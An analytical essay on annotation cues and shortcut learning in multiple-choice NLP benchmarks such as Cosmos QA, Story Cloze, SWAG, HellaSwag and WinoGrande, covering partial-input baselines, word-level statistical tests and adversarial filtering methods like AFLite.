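In the last row, BERT and people, whose $r$ was 92%, would differ by 67 points in inference, two and a half times the difference in their scores. The last column also shows that the share of items solved by inference more than doubled even by this strictest count, which qualifies the earlier observation that most of the progress since BERT is visible without the passage.

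The calculation assumes that cues are as common on the items BERT can solve by inference as on those it cannot, but nobody knows whether this is true. If every cue fell on an item that BERT could solve by inference anyway, cues would have contributed nothing and $r$ would be 56% on every row. If every cue fell on an item that BERT could not solve by inference, $r$ would be 36% on the second row and 15% on the third. The true value of $r$ is probably higher than the table shows, because a silly distractor makes an item easier to solve both by inference and from cues.

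The 25% on the last row is also too harsh because the calculation counts everything a model can do without the passage as a cue. A model that infers the disability from the question about getting dressed has used the knowledge the test is about, but it gets no credit for doing so.

### Whether a model with the whole item still uses the cues

The calculation also assumes that a model that could use a cue without the passage still uses it when given the passage. A good partial-input score does not establish this. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare the situation to training a person on examples that allow cheating. The person has to cheat to make any progress when the relevant text is hidden, but may well learn to do the task properly when all of it is visible.

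Researchers used inference data to test whether models rely on cues in one part of an item. They chose items that a model shown only part of the item, or a simple word-counting model, had answered correctly, since these were the most likely to contain cues. They then rewrote the context so that the right answer changed, and left the sentence with the suspected cue as it was. In one item, the first sentence describes a little girl walking an ox in a lush green field, so the second sentence, which says she is riding her ox in a desert, must be false. In the edited version, the first sentence has her sitting on the ox as it carries her through the Sahara, which makes the second sentence true. A model that relied on the second sentence alone would give the same answer to both versions.

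RoBERTa, trained on complete and unedited items, gave the new right answer on about three quarters of the 600 edited items. A word-counting model got 16% right on one half of them and 24% on the other. RoBERTa did much worse when the edit changed the answer from "might be true" to "must be true", getting only 42% of those items right. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high partial-input score is a warning that a model might be ignoring the context, but doesn't prove that it is. A follow-up, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), found that whether models ignore the context varies by dataset.

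If BERT likewise made less use of cues when it had the passage, the true $c$ is smaller than the table assumes and $r$ is larger. There is also an error in the opposite direction, because a partial-input test can miss cues that appear only when a model sees two parts of the item together. Feng and colleagues showed this by giving BERT the second sentence of each SNLI item plus the last noun of the first. Accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, so the extra noun corrected 15% of the model's errors. In one corrected item, the noun was "camera" and the sentence was "The young boy is crying". The model correctly answered that the sentence was false, and in similar training items children with a camera had been smiling.

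The wrong options in Cosmos QA borrow words from the passage, which is an obvious candidate for such a cue. A model can detect this overlap only if it has the passage as well as the options, and it could then learn to avoid options that repeat the passage. Some of the 24 points that BERT gains from the passage without the question may come from avoiding such options, in which case even the 45% in the middle row is too high.

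So 45% is not a strict lower limit, but it seems the most reasonable of the three values. It excludes what the model could get right from the options alone, which has little to do with reading or reasoning about the passage, but still gives the model credit for understanding the question.

### Common sense that needs no passage

Much of the literature treats success on partial input as evidence of cheating. Ho, Meissner and colleagues (2022) write in *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* that if a model does well with part of the item missing, one can infer that the missing text was unnecessary and that the model used shortcuts. The missing text was unnecessary for the items the model reliably gets right, but it doesn't follow that the model used shortcuts. Poliak and colleagues had already distinguished two things that a model might use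 in place of the missing text. One is background knowledge about the world, which they thought might be a justifiable part of understanding language. Only the other, knowledge of statistical irregularities in the dataset, is a shortcut.

Liusie and colleagues argued that a good part of passage-free success is of the first kind. One of their examples comes from RACE++, an enlarged version of RACE. The question is what Mina's sister is called, and the options are Sue, Emma, Jenny and David. A reader can rule out David without the passage because it is usually a man's name.

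They measured how far a model gets by this sort of reasoning. A passage-free model gives each option $y$ a probability $P(y)$, and its uncertainty is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_{y} P(y)\log_2 P(y).$$

The *effective number of options* is $2^H$. If the model gives all four options equal probability, this is 4. If it rules out David and splits the probability equally among the sisters, it is 3. If it gives one option 97% and the others 1% each, it is about 1.2. On a well-made reading test, it should be close to 4 for every question. On RACE++, where the passage-free model scored 57.3%, it was close to 1 for many questions and between 2 and 3 for others. After a small adjustment to the probabilities, the model's confidence matched its accuracy well, so its high-confidence answers were usually right.

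Their second measure is the drop in entropy when the model gets the passage, which estimates the *mutual information* between passage and answer. With four options, it can be at most 2 bits. In theory it can't be negative, but the estimate uses two separately trained models, and it was negative for a small fraction of questions. The model that doesn't see the passage did badly on these. Liusie and colleagues think the passages in these questions contradict what one would normally expect.

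They then gave questions to three graduate students without the passages. On the 100 questions where the passage-free model had been most certain, the students got 92% right and the model 99%. On the 100 where it had been least certain, the students got 32% and the model 24%. They also tried 50 questions with high mutual information and 50 with low. Seeing the passage raised the students' accuracy by 69 points on the first group and by 25 on the second. (The text of the paper has 71 and 22, but the difference is immaterial.)

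The students had never trained on RACE++ and could not have known its statistical quirks. Since they still got 92% of these questions right, the questions must be answerable from ordinary knowledge and sensible elimination. This is good evidence about the 100 clearest cases, but they are less than 2% of the 5,642 test questions, and they come from school exams rather than Cosmos QA. The experiment does not show whether the model relied on knowledge or quirks for the many questions on which it was moderately confident.

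In the same study, Liusie and colleagues also trained ELECTRA on RACE++ and tested it on Cosmos QA, which was not in its training data.

| ELECTRA trained on | Complete item | No passage | Options only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos QA | 84.5 | 68.5 | 57.4 |
| RACE++ | 70.1 | 54.0 | 21.4 |

The options-only score falls below chance. Whatever ELECTRA had learned from the options of Cosmos QA was specific to that dataset, as one would expect of writers' habits. The passage-free score falls much less. A model with no training on these writers' items still got 54.0% of them right from the question and the options, which gave it two thirds of the above-chance accuracy of the model trained on Cosmos QA. *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests* (Raina, Liusie and Gales, 2023) repeated this with a similar model and reports 52.8%.

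Some of this may still be test-taking skill, because people who write distractors in a hurry probably make some of the same mistakes across tests. But most of it must come from knowing which answers make sense for which questions, and on a test of common sense that counts in the model's favour.

In the table, training ELECTRA on Cosmos QA's own items instead of RACE++ raised its score by 14.4 points when it was given the passage and by 14.5 points when it was never given one. Because the gains were nearly equal, the training probably taught ELECTRA more about how Cosmos QA's questions and answers go together than about reading blogs.

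### Good common sense, bad reading test

Whether passage-free success is a flaw depends on what the test is meant to measure. It is clearly a flaw in an exam for language learners, since a candidate could answer some questions correctly without understanding the text. Professionally written exams have this problem too. In *Analysis of the Cambridge Multiple-Choice Questions Reading Dataset*, Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2023) examined 448 questions from English exams, each answered by at least 100 people in trials. A passage-free ELECTRA model trained on RACE++ scored between 49% and 51% at all four difficulty levels. The same kind of model, with the same training, scored 53% or 54% on Cosmos QA. For a model trained on neither dataset, then, crowdworkers' questions about blogs were only slightly easier to guess than carefully tested exam questions.

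Some questions can rarely be guessed. For *OKBench* (2025), a test built automatically from recent news, annotators got 10% right without the article and everything right after reading it. But common sense cannot supply the recent facts those questions are about, and a commonsense question by its nature relies heavily on general knowledge. One of the crowdworkers who wrote questions for Ashida and Sugawara said it was practically impossible to write any that required the passage, unless small children were answering.

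Results on their test, Possible Stories, support what this worker said. Every story comes with four endings, all of them possible, and the question asks which one best fits a condition, such as being the most negative. A DeBERTa model trained on the test scored only 29.1% from the endings alone, so the options contain very few cues. It scored 86.4% when it also had the question, and 88.5% when it had the story too. The test requires some understanding of people but hardly tests reading, because you can tell which of four endings is the saddest without knowing how the story began.

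Larger models can answer a larger share of questions without the text. *SCOP* (2025), a test of how language models read, started with 37,023 items from existing datasets and discarded the 91% that GPT-4o or a large Llama model could answer without the document. That figure overstates the problem, because one lucky answer from either model was enough to discard an item. With four options, two models guessing blindly and independently would discard 44% of items, so luck alone cannot account for the 91%. The models may also have remembered some of the documents from their training.

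Replacing the crowdworkers with language models does not help much either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers shown only the second sentence of each pair can also guess the answers in inference datasets written by language models.

### The missing human score

To know what this means for the gap, it would help to have people's scores on Cosmos QA without the passage. Huang and colleagues collected only their checkers' opinions on which items a reader could answer without it. The checkers gave these opinions with the passage in front of them, and it is hard to judge whether you could have guessed an answer once you know it.

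If people scored 60% without the passage, to use an invented figure, they would be only 4 points ahead of the passage-free BERT, and nearly all of the 27-point gap between people and BERT on complete items would come from people's better use of the passage. If they scored 80%, also an invented figure, they would be 24 points ahead without the passage. The passage would then help them only slightly more than it helped BERT, and almost all of the gap would come from people's better general knowledge of what people do and why.

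The experiment with the three graduate students comes closest to measuring this. Without the passage, the students and ELECTRA both averaged 61.7% on the 200 questions at the two extremes of certainty. If this carried over to Cosmos QA, the first case would be nearer the truth, and the models would mainly lack the ability to combine their knowledge with a particular text. But the 200 questions are an unusual selection from a different test, and ELECTRA is a much stronger model than BERT. Testing three people on a few hundred Cosmos QA items without the passages would take an afternoon and give better evidence.

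## Cues in the right and wrong answers

Given only the four answer options of each Cosmos QA item, BERT picked the right one 40.3% of the time. The wording of right answers must therefore differ from that of wrong ones, even though a single crowdworker wrote all the answers to each question.

A right answer has to fit the passage, so the worker tends to describe something ordinary, sometimes adding a detail or qualification to make it safer. A distractor only has to be wrong, and a quick way to make a sentence wrong is to make it extreme or unkind, as with the mother who leaves her baby alone at home. Right and wrong answers can therefore differ in length, tone and specificity. If the worker borrows phrases from the passage for only one kind of answer, overlap with the passage becomes a cue too. If the distractors are all variations on one idea, the right answer stands out.

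### Story endings

Researchers found cues like these in the Story Cloze Test, a commonsense test from 2016. Crowdworkers read the first four sentences of a short story and wrote one right ending and one wrong one. In one story, John acts silly to get the attention of a girl at work, she tells him to grow up, and he confesses that he was trying to make her like him. In the right ending, she finds this charming and gives him a second chance, while in the wrong one John is happy about being rejected.

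The same person wrote both endings of each story in the test, so differences between authors could not help a program. Each ending had to make sense on its own, and other workers rated the finished stories. Nine simple programs scored about 50%, the same as guessing.

In *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017) nevertheless got 72.4% without using the stories. Their program is a logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features of each ending: the number of words, short runs of characters, and sequences of up to five words in which most content words are replaced by their word class, such as "noun". At about the same time, Cai, Tu and Gimpel got 72.5% from the endings alone. The best earlier program, which did use the stories, had scored 74.7%. Schwartz and colleagues reached 75.2% by combining their style features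 with a language model that used the stories, and people scored 100%. So this test also had a gap of about 25 points, but a program could score within 3 points of the best machine result without using the stories.

None of the cues is strong. Right endings were slightly longer, averaging 8.75 words to 8.47 for wrong ones, and had more pronouns, adjectives and uses of "and". Wrong endings had more negative words such as "hates", and more often began with a name and ended with a noun. Schwartz and colleagues point out that some of these differences also separate lies from truthful writing.

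The classifier was right only 64.5% of the time when it judged one ending at a time, but 72.4% of the time when it compared a story's two endings. A rough model shows how weak cues can raise scores on a multiple-choice test. Suppose the classifier's ratings of right and wrong endings form two overlapping bell curves, just far enough apart to give 64.5% on single endings. Picking the better-rated of two endings would then succeed 70% of the time. On a four-option test with three independent distractors, picking the best-rated option would succeed 47% of the time, against 25% for guessing. BERT, a far stronger program, got only 40.3% on Cosmos QA using only the options, which suggests that those options reveal less about the right answer than the Story Cloze endings do.

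Instructions to the writers may reduce such cues. In COPA, an older commonsense test, the writers had to be as brief as possible and avoid names and slang. The style classifier scored 53.2% on COPA, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But COPA has only 1,000 items, which may explain part of the low score.

### Precautions in Cosmos QA

Huang and colleagues knew about this problem. They advised their workers to put words from the passage into the wrong answers, and also encouraged them to make all the answers to a question similar in length and style.

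The advice about passage words was effective against older programs. In one item, a blogger clears out two kitchen cupboards. The passage mentions that Dustin's parents like to drop off boxes of food, and the question is why the blogger decided to clean. The right answer is that more food was coming and they needed room. An attention network from before BERT chose the option that shares the most words with the passage, which was that the blogger had split up with Dustin and wanted to get rid of "his old stuff". But for a model that trains on thousands of such items, the overlap becomes a cue that an answer is wrong.

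The workers also had little time. Huang and colleagues paid them $0.70 per passage, which came to about $14.80 an hour, so an average passage took less than three minutes. In that time a worker wrote up to two questions, each with up to two right answers and three wrong ones.

Professional exam writers have stricter rules. In *EMBRACE*, Zyrianova, Kalpakchi and Boye (2023) checked the high-school test questions in RACE. Under the standards they cite, all options should have the same grammatical structure and about the same length. They also counted it as an error when three options were of one type and the fourth of another, because a pupil might then find the answer without reading the text.

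A more thorough approach is to give every distractor a role. Berzak, Malmaud and Levy (2020), in *STARC*, wrote 486 questions on news articles for learners of English. In each question, one distractor is a plausible misunderstanding of the sentences that contain the answer, another refers to a different part of the passage, and the third sounds plausible but has no basis in the passage. Their guidelines recommend wording all four options similarly or making all four clearly different. If one option stands out, it should not be the right answer more often than it is any one type of distractor. The right answers in the finished test average 7.2 words, within the range of averages for the three types of distractor (6.9 to 8.1).

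Without the passages, RoBERTa answered 37.2% of these questions correctly, compared with 47.1% on RACE. That is a clear improvement, but it might be hard to repeat for Cosmos QA, because a commonsense test needs questions that call for speculation or much knowledge of the world, and Berzak and colleagues tried to avoid those.

### "None of the above"

One cue in Cosmos QA came from the test makers rather than the crowdworkers. Huang and colleagues made "None of the above" the right answer in 2,369 items and replaced a distractor with it in 70% of the others. It is therefore right in only about 9% of the items that contain it, and a blind guesser who never picks it gets about 30% of those items right instead of 25%. The remaining 28% of items lack the phrase, so accuracy on them stays at 25%, and the average over the whole dataset is 28.8%.

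Huang and colleagues also report that the phrase is the right answer more often in the development items (8.7%) and test items (8.4%) of the released dataset than in the training items (5.9%). These percentages add up to about 2,360 items, which agrees with their count of 2,369 apart from rounding. If they inserted the phrase as a distractor at the same 70% rate everywhere, it is right in 11.6% of the test items that contain it, and guessing at random without ever picking it scores 28.2% on the whole test set.

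Avoiding the phrase therefore raises a score by about 3 points. BERT scored 15 points above chance when given only the answer options, so this cue could account for a fifth of that margin, and the rest must come from the writers' wording. A model can also learn this cue from fine-tuning, which human test-takers have little chance to do. The phrase appeared about 18,400 times in BERT's training data with the right answer marked, while the crowdworkers behind the human score presumably answered some items with no feedback.

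The 2019 error analysis gives some idea of how far the models relied on this cue. Huang and colleagues examined 100 errors, 14 of which were on items where "None of the above" was right. Their model missed 31.7% of the development items, so these errors correspond to about 4.4% of all items. "None of the above" is the right answer to 8.7% of items, so the model seems to have missed about half of these, compared with 30% of the others. With only 14 errors, the true share missed could be anywhere from a third to four fifths. Still, a model that had learned to ignore the phrase would have missed all of these items.

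The phrase also explains why right answers in Cosmos QA are longer on average than wrong ones, at 8.5 words against 8.0. It is only five words long, and it makes up 22% of the wrong options but 7% of the right ones. Without it, the two averages are within about a tenth of a word of each other, so the workers seem to have followed the advice about length.

### Testing every word

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a way to look for cues without training a model. For each word, collect all the options that contain it and count how many of them are right. If the word gives nothing away, this share, $\hat p$, should be close to the chance rate $p_0$, which is 1/4 with four options. The test statistic is

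$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of options containing the word. Suppose a word appears in 200 options and 80 of them are right. Then $\hat p$ is 0.40 and $z$ is 4.9. If it appears in 50 options and 20 are right, the share is the same but $z$ is only 2.4, because luck more easily produces such a share in a small sample.

A cutoff of 2.3 flags about 1% of the words that have no connection with the right answer. That is too lenient for testing every word in a dataset, since 15,000 such words would produce about 150 false alarms. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 1% by the number of words tested and so keeps the risk of even one false alarm at about 1%. For Cosmos QA, this raises the cutoff to about 4.8.

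Gardner and colleagues also modelled how writers produce these patterns. They assume that a writer who is about to use a certain word in an answer of the wrong kind changes his mind with probability $r$ and writes something else. They work this out for two labels, and the same argument for four options gives

$$\hat p \approx \frac{1}{4-3r}.$$

With $r = 0$ this is 25%. It rises to 40% if a writer avoids the word in half of the distractors where it would otherwise appear. The formula does not depend on the number of items, so collecting more data from the same writers does not weaken the cue and only makes it easier to detect.

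Ashida and Sugawara applied the test to the training items of several datasets, including their own Possible Stories.

| Test | Words of option text | Different words tried | Pass at 1% | Pass with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible Stories | 210,000 | 3,990 | 12 | 0 |
| Cosmos QA | 790,000 | 15,472 | 421 | 84 |
| RACE | 1,860,000 | 35,762 | 475 | 104 |

(The amounts of text are estimates from the number of questions and the average length of the options.)

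In Cosmos QA, 84 words pass the strict test, while none do in Possible Stories. The cue words in Cosmos QA include "enjoy", "life" and "or", and Ashida and Sugawara list "none of the above choice" as another strong indicator. Given the counts above, that phrase must indicate a wrong answer.

The contrast between 84 and 0 exaggerates the difference between the two tests. Cosmos QA has almost four times as much option text, and $z$ grows with the square root of the number of appearances. A word would need a $z$ of about 9 in Cosmos QA to be expected to pass in a dataset as small as Possible Stories. Gardner and colleagues saw the same effect in SNLI, where a random 24% of the data contained far fewer detectable cues than the whole. Possible Stories also uses the same four endings for several questions, so an ending that is right for one question is usually wrong for the next, which brings every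 word closer to 25%. Unlike the effect of size, this is a real strength of the design. RACE is a better comparison for Cosmos QA. It has more than twice as much text but only 20 more words that pass, so Cosmos QA has more cues for its size.

Some of the 84 words may not themselves be cues. "None of the above" accounts for so many wrong options that the other options in the training set are right 28.7% of the time. If the test uses 25% as the chance rate, any word that appears in more than about 3,300 options can be expected to pass, even if the crowdworkers used it equally often in right and wrong answers. Perhaps two dozen words, such as "the" and "to", are that common. The test also treats every appearance of a word as independent. But when a Cosmos QA worker wrote two right answers to a question, Huang and colleagues made two items with the same three wrong answers, so the words in those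 wrong answers are counted twice.

A detectable cue need not affect a model's answers. To check, Gardner and colleagues gave single words as input to a model trained on SNLI. For each of SNLI's three categories, they compared the 50 words with the highest $z$ to the 50 with the lowest. The model gave the category a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the high-$z$ words than for the low-$z$ words. On RTE, a similar dataset about a hundredth the size, the difference was 2 points. They admit that a one-word input is unnatural and may not show how the model treats the word in a sentence.

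### Skill or shortcut

Gardner and colleagues argue that in any task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single word and the right answer is spurious. Their example is the word "amazing", which appears more often in positive film reviews. A program for sorting reviews should use that correlation. But anyone who knows English can think of a sentence in which "amazing" is sarcastic or negated, so a program should not score better on a test of understanding by relying on the word.

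This is a demanding standard for a commonsense test, because much of common sense is knowing what people usually do. "Enjoy" may be more common in right answers partly because people tend to do what they enjoy. The word test cannot separate such knowledge from a writer's habit.

The question came up again in 2025 because large language models can write out their reasoning before they answer. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models 1,000 items from each of three tests: ARC (school science), MMLU (college subjects) and SuperGPQA (graduate subjects). The models had to choose an answer without seeing the question. Unlike BERT, they had no training phase on marked items, where they could have learned the test writers' habits. All of them scored well above chance, and OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, where guessing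 gives about 25%.

Balepur and colleagues then classified the strategies in 180 pieces of written reasoning that three of the models produced on ARC. Some strategies were superficial, as when one model preferred the answer 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. But the models also recalled facts, ruled out statements that are false in any context (such as that rabbits eat mice), and tried to work out the missing question. Their guesses at the question matched the real one in meaning 83% of the time when they chose the right answer and 9% of the time when they chose a wrong one. The figures for MMLU were 77% and 13%. Balepur and colleagues conclude that answering correctly from the options alone does not by itself show that a model or a dataset is flawed.

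The 83% is weaker support for this conclusion than it looks. A model might work out the question and then answer it, or it might choose an option for some other reason and then make up a question that fits. A question made up to fit the right option will often resemble the real one, so both processes produce a high match rate for right answers and a low one for wrong answers. Some of the items may also have been in the models' training data. Balepur and colleagues could not rule this out, although none of the guessed questions matched the original word for word.

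A model's written reasoning may not describe how it reached its answer, so the researchers ran three checks. The models mostly kept the same answer whether or not they wrote out their reasoning. GPT-5 correctly identified which option a model had picked from its reasoning more than 90% of the time. When the researchers altered 42 items in obvious ways, such as including the right option twice, the models always either mentioned the alteration or changed their answer. Following earlier work, the researchers call the reasoning "soft evidence". That seems fair, because a duplicated option is hard to overlook, and a model that mentions one could still be influenced by a slight preference for longer or kinder answers that doesn't appear in its reasoning.

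They also show how a single item can contain a shortcut. The item asks what could best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the correct answer, the car engine, because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. They fixed the item by replacing the engine with a gas stove, and the model then wrongly picked the glass bottle as the odd one out. Zyrianova and colleagues looked for this kind of shortcut in RACE.

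Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, take the opposite view. They regard options-only success as a defect caused by the format itself, not by careless writing. They propose dropping the options and having the model answer in its own words. A second model then decides whether that answer means the same as a reference answer. They found that this method agreed with human grading much better than multiple-choice scores did, and that it changed the ranking of several models. According to *New paper it is time to move on from MCQs for LLM*, a post announcing the work, small open models are good enough to do the matching, and the procedure costs less than a multiple-choice evaluation.

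*Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* compares 27 models on 15 tests with and without the answer options. Models built for reasoning were especially good at exploiting the options, and some scored much higher with them than on open-ended versions of the same questions. Making the distractors harder did not reliably fix this, which is evidence that better item writing will not be enough. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, would still keep the multiple-choice format and improve it with methods from educational testing.

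The dispute is partly about what a score is used for. Chandak and colleagues have the better case if the score is meant to measure how well a model answers questions, because a model that eliminates options by clever reasoning still has not answered the question. But success from the options alone is weak evidence that a model lacks some ability, since that success may come from the knowledge being tested.

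The BERT of 2019 seems more likely to have relied on learned habits than on clever elimination, since it had over 25,000 marked items to learn from. ELECTRA's fall to 21.4% on Cosmos QA's options when trained on English exams instead also suggests this, but "None of the above" may exaggerate that fall. A model that had not learned to avoid the phrase would fall to about 22% by choosing it in half of the items where it appears and guessing on the rest. The exam-trained model could therefore have some general skill at spotting silly answers despite its low score. Scoring it only on the 28% of items without the phrase would show whether it does.

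## Keeping the questions that a model gets wrong

Huang and colleagues tried to keep cues out of Cosmos QA by advising its writers, but only partly succeeded. Other test makers use a model, which can detect patterns too faint for a person to notice. This method, called adversarial filtering, comes in two forms. One keeps every item but replaces distractors that the model easily rules out. The other removes whole items that the model gets right. Both make a test harder for models, so the gap between human and machine scores can widen even when neither people nor models have changed.

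### An invented example

Suppose a test has 1,000 items. A model gets 680 right and people get 940 right, so the gap is 26 points, about the same as on Cosmos QA. The test makers then remove 500 of the items that the model got right. People made 10 of their 60 mistakes on those items.

On the 500 items that remain, the model answers 180 correctly (36%) and people answer 450 correctly (90%). The gap is now 54 points, although neither the model's ability nor people's ability has changed.

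A reader who knows what the makers removed can work out the model's score on the original test. The model got all 500 removed items right, so it scored (180 + 500) / 1,000, or 68%. The 36% is misleading when people take it as a measure of how well the model does the task.

A second model might also have got 680 items right, but not all the same ones. If it answered 420 of the 500 removed items correctly, it has 260 right answers left, which is 52% of the remaining items. The two models scored the same on the full test, but they are now 16 points apart because the makers happened to use one of them as the filter.

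### SWAG and HellaSwag

Zellers and colleagues built SWAG, the test about what happens next in a video, by replacing distractors. The right ending usually comes from a real caption. For each item, a language model wrote 1,023 other endings, and Zellers and colleagues chose among them as follows:

1. Give each item a provisional set of nine machine-written endings.
2. Split the items at random and train a group of small classifiers on 80% of them to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
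3. In the other 20%, find distractors that the classifiers rate below the real ending. Replace two of them with endings from the pool that the classifiers rate higher.
4. Repeat with a new random split.

The classifiers picked the real ending about 60% of the time at first, but their accuracy was close to chance by the end. Crowdworkers then checked the results.

These classifiers worked on style. Three of them saw only the second sentence, and the fourth used the lengths of the texts and how predictable the wording was to a language model. They had almost no information about what had just happened in the video, so they could hardly predict what would happen next. Using them is a sensible way to remove stylistic cues without also removing whatever a model can infer. But the filter can only remove cues that these four small classifiers can find.

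In the original experiments, people scored 88% on SWAG and no model reached 60%. Two months later Google released BERT, which scored about 86% and narrowed the gap from nearly 30 points to about 2.

BERT may have had more common sense than its predecessors, or it could have learned to recognise machine-written text. People had written nearly all the right endings, and a rather weak language model had written the wrong ones. A result from the Cosmos QA paper favours the second explanation. Huang and colleagues trained BERT on SWAG alone and tested it on Cosmos QA, where it scored 28.5%, barely above chance. When they trained it on the English exams in RACE instead, it scored 42.5%. This is not proof, because SWAG, unlike Cosmos QA, has no questions. But many Cosmos QA questions are about what happens next, and a model that had learned to answer that in general should have done better.

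*HellaSwag* (2019) kept the procedure and used BERT-large as the filter. Sometimes BERT failed to learn anything and stayed at about 25%, and the paper skipped the replacement step for that round. A similar failure may explain DeBERTa's odd score on Cosmos QA without the question. People scored above 95% on the finished HellaSwag test, and the best model scored below 48%.

The best score on predicting what happens next rose from under 60% to 86% with BERT, then fell to under 48% on HellaSwag, all in less than a year. The score fell because the test was harder, not because BERT had become worse. The filter made HellaSwag harder, and so did its longer texts, some of them from the how-to website WikiHow.

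Replacing distractors can let in endings that fool a model because they really are good. When crowdworkers checked the filtered SWAG endings, they rated 33% of the machine-written ones as likely, compared with 80% of the real ones. Zellers and colleagues dropped any machine-written ending that a worker considered the best of the six shown, but one rated only as likely could stay in as a distractor. HellaSwag had a stronger filter, so one would expect it to have more distractors that are as good as the right answer. Chizhov and colleagues found such items in a 2025 audit and released a corrected subset called GoldenSwag.

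### Removing items with AFLite

When people write a test's distractors, there is no pool of a thousand spares, so the filter has to remove whole items. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known method, AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering), to build the WinoGrande test.

WinoGrande imitates the Winograd Schema Challenge, an older set of 273 expert-written puzzles. In one WinoGrande item, Robert woke up at nine and Samuel at six, so one of them had less time to get ready for school, and the reader has to say which. Crowdworkers wrote the items in pairs that differ in a word or so, such as "less" and "more", which reverses the answer. Three other workers checked each item, and about 53,000 items passed. AFLite then worked like this:

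1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on 6,000 of the items, including 1,000 for checking its progress, and discard those items.
2. Run the other 47,000 through this RoBERTa and save its internal representation of each one, which is a long list of numbers.
3. Pick 10,000 items at random and train a linear classifier (a weighted sum with a cutoff) on their representations. Let it predict the answers to all the other items.
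4. Do this 64 times with different random picks.
5. Give each item $i$ a predictability score, the share of correct predictions among the classifiers that did not train on it:

$$\tilde p(i) = \frac{\text{correct predictions for } i}{\text{all predictions for } i}$$

6. Remove the 500 items with the highest scores, as long as those scores are at least 0.75.
7. Go back to step 3 with what is left, and stop when fewer than 500 items reach 0.75 or only 10,000 items remain.

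In the first round, each item gets about 50 predictions. An item with 40 correct predictions scores 0.80 and is a candidate for removal, while an item with 30 stays. Cutting the set from 47,000 items to 12,282 takes about 70 rounds. Towards the end, most of the remaining items are needed for training, so each item's score depends on only about a dozen predictions and is much noisier.

On the filtered test, people scored 94.0% when three of them voted on each answer, and the best model, a RoBERTa, scored 79.1%. Guessing gives 50%. Models that saw only the words from just before the blank to the end of the sentence scored between 50% and 52%, so simple word associations no longer helped.

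Sakaguchi and colleagues also printed some of the removed items. In one, a monkey enjoys some balls and ignores some blocks because he finds "them" exciting, and the reader has to say which toys "them" refers to. In the paired item, he finds them dull. The researchers consider this a dataset bias because a program can match the positive word to what the monkey liked. But a person would solve the item in much the same way, and knowing that animals play with what excites them is common sense, even if it is very easy.

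Results in a footnote of the paper also suggest that the filter removed more than cues. The 79.1% came from a RoBERTa trained on 40,938 items, over three quarters of which AFLite had rejected for the test. When Sakaguchi and colleagues trained it only on the 9,248 training items that survived the filter, it did no better than guessing. When they trained it on about as many items (10,234) without that restriction, it scored 74.7%. RoBERTa therefore learned something from the rejected items that worked on the surviving ones. Either that was real skill, or the surviving items still contain some of the cues that the filter was meant to remove.

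*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) objects that the filter often removed one item of a pair and left the other, although the pairing is what defines a Winograd schema. Sakaguchi and colleagues put the share of such leftover items at about a third, and the 2022 paper puts it at slightly more than half. By then, a model called UNICORN had scored 91.2% on WinoGrande, in the paper's view "despite little progress in commonsense reasoning". If that is right, filtering had only delayed the problem it was meant to solve. *WinoWhat* (2025) reports that GPT-4 scored 87.5% when given a few examples.

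### Cues, or items that are simply easy

*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) gives the main defence of AFLite. It describes the ideal as finding the subset, of at least a given size, on which a classifier's accuracy on unseen items is lowest. Checking every subset is impossible, so AFLite approximates this by repeatedly removing the most predictable items.

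They first tried the filter on artificial data with known cues. The task was to say which of two rings a point belonged to. A linear classifier cannot do this, because no straight line separates the rings, but a more flexible classifier can. They then gave three quarters of the points an extra feature that revealed the answer. The filter removed this cue and left the real task mostly intact. In the version with the widest separation between the rings, filtering lowered the linear classifier's score from 83.5% to 50.7%, but the flexible one's only from 97.0% to 90.7%.

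This works because the filter in the artificial case could not classify points without the cue, so any point it got right had one. The filter in WinoGrande, AFLite, can get items right without a cue. Its classifiers are also linear, but they use the representations of a RoBERTa model that has already trained on the task. If RoBERTa has inferred the right answer, its representation probably reflects that, and a linear classifier can detect it. AFLite then removes the item regardless of how RoBERTa found the answer.

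Le Bras and colleagues also filtered SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs, with three models. They trained a new RoBERTa on each filtered version and calculated a human score from the labels five annotators had given each item.

| Model used as filter | RoBERTa's score | Human score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6 | 88.1 | −4.5 |
| ESIM, an older attention network | 78.9 | 82.3 | 3.4 |
| BERT | 71.4 | 80.3 | 8.9 |
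| RoBERTa | 62.6 | 77.8 | 15.2 |

RoBERTa scores 4.5 points above people before filtering and 15.2 points below them after the strictest filter. Part of its 30-point drop comes from having less training data, since that filter left only 92,000 of 550,000 training items. But RoBERTa still scored 88.3% after training on 92,000 items drawn at random, so the smaller training set explains only about 4 points of the drop.

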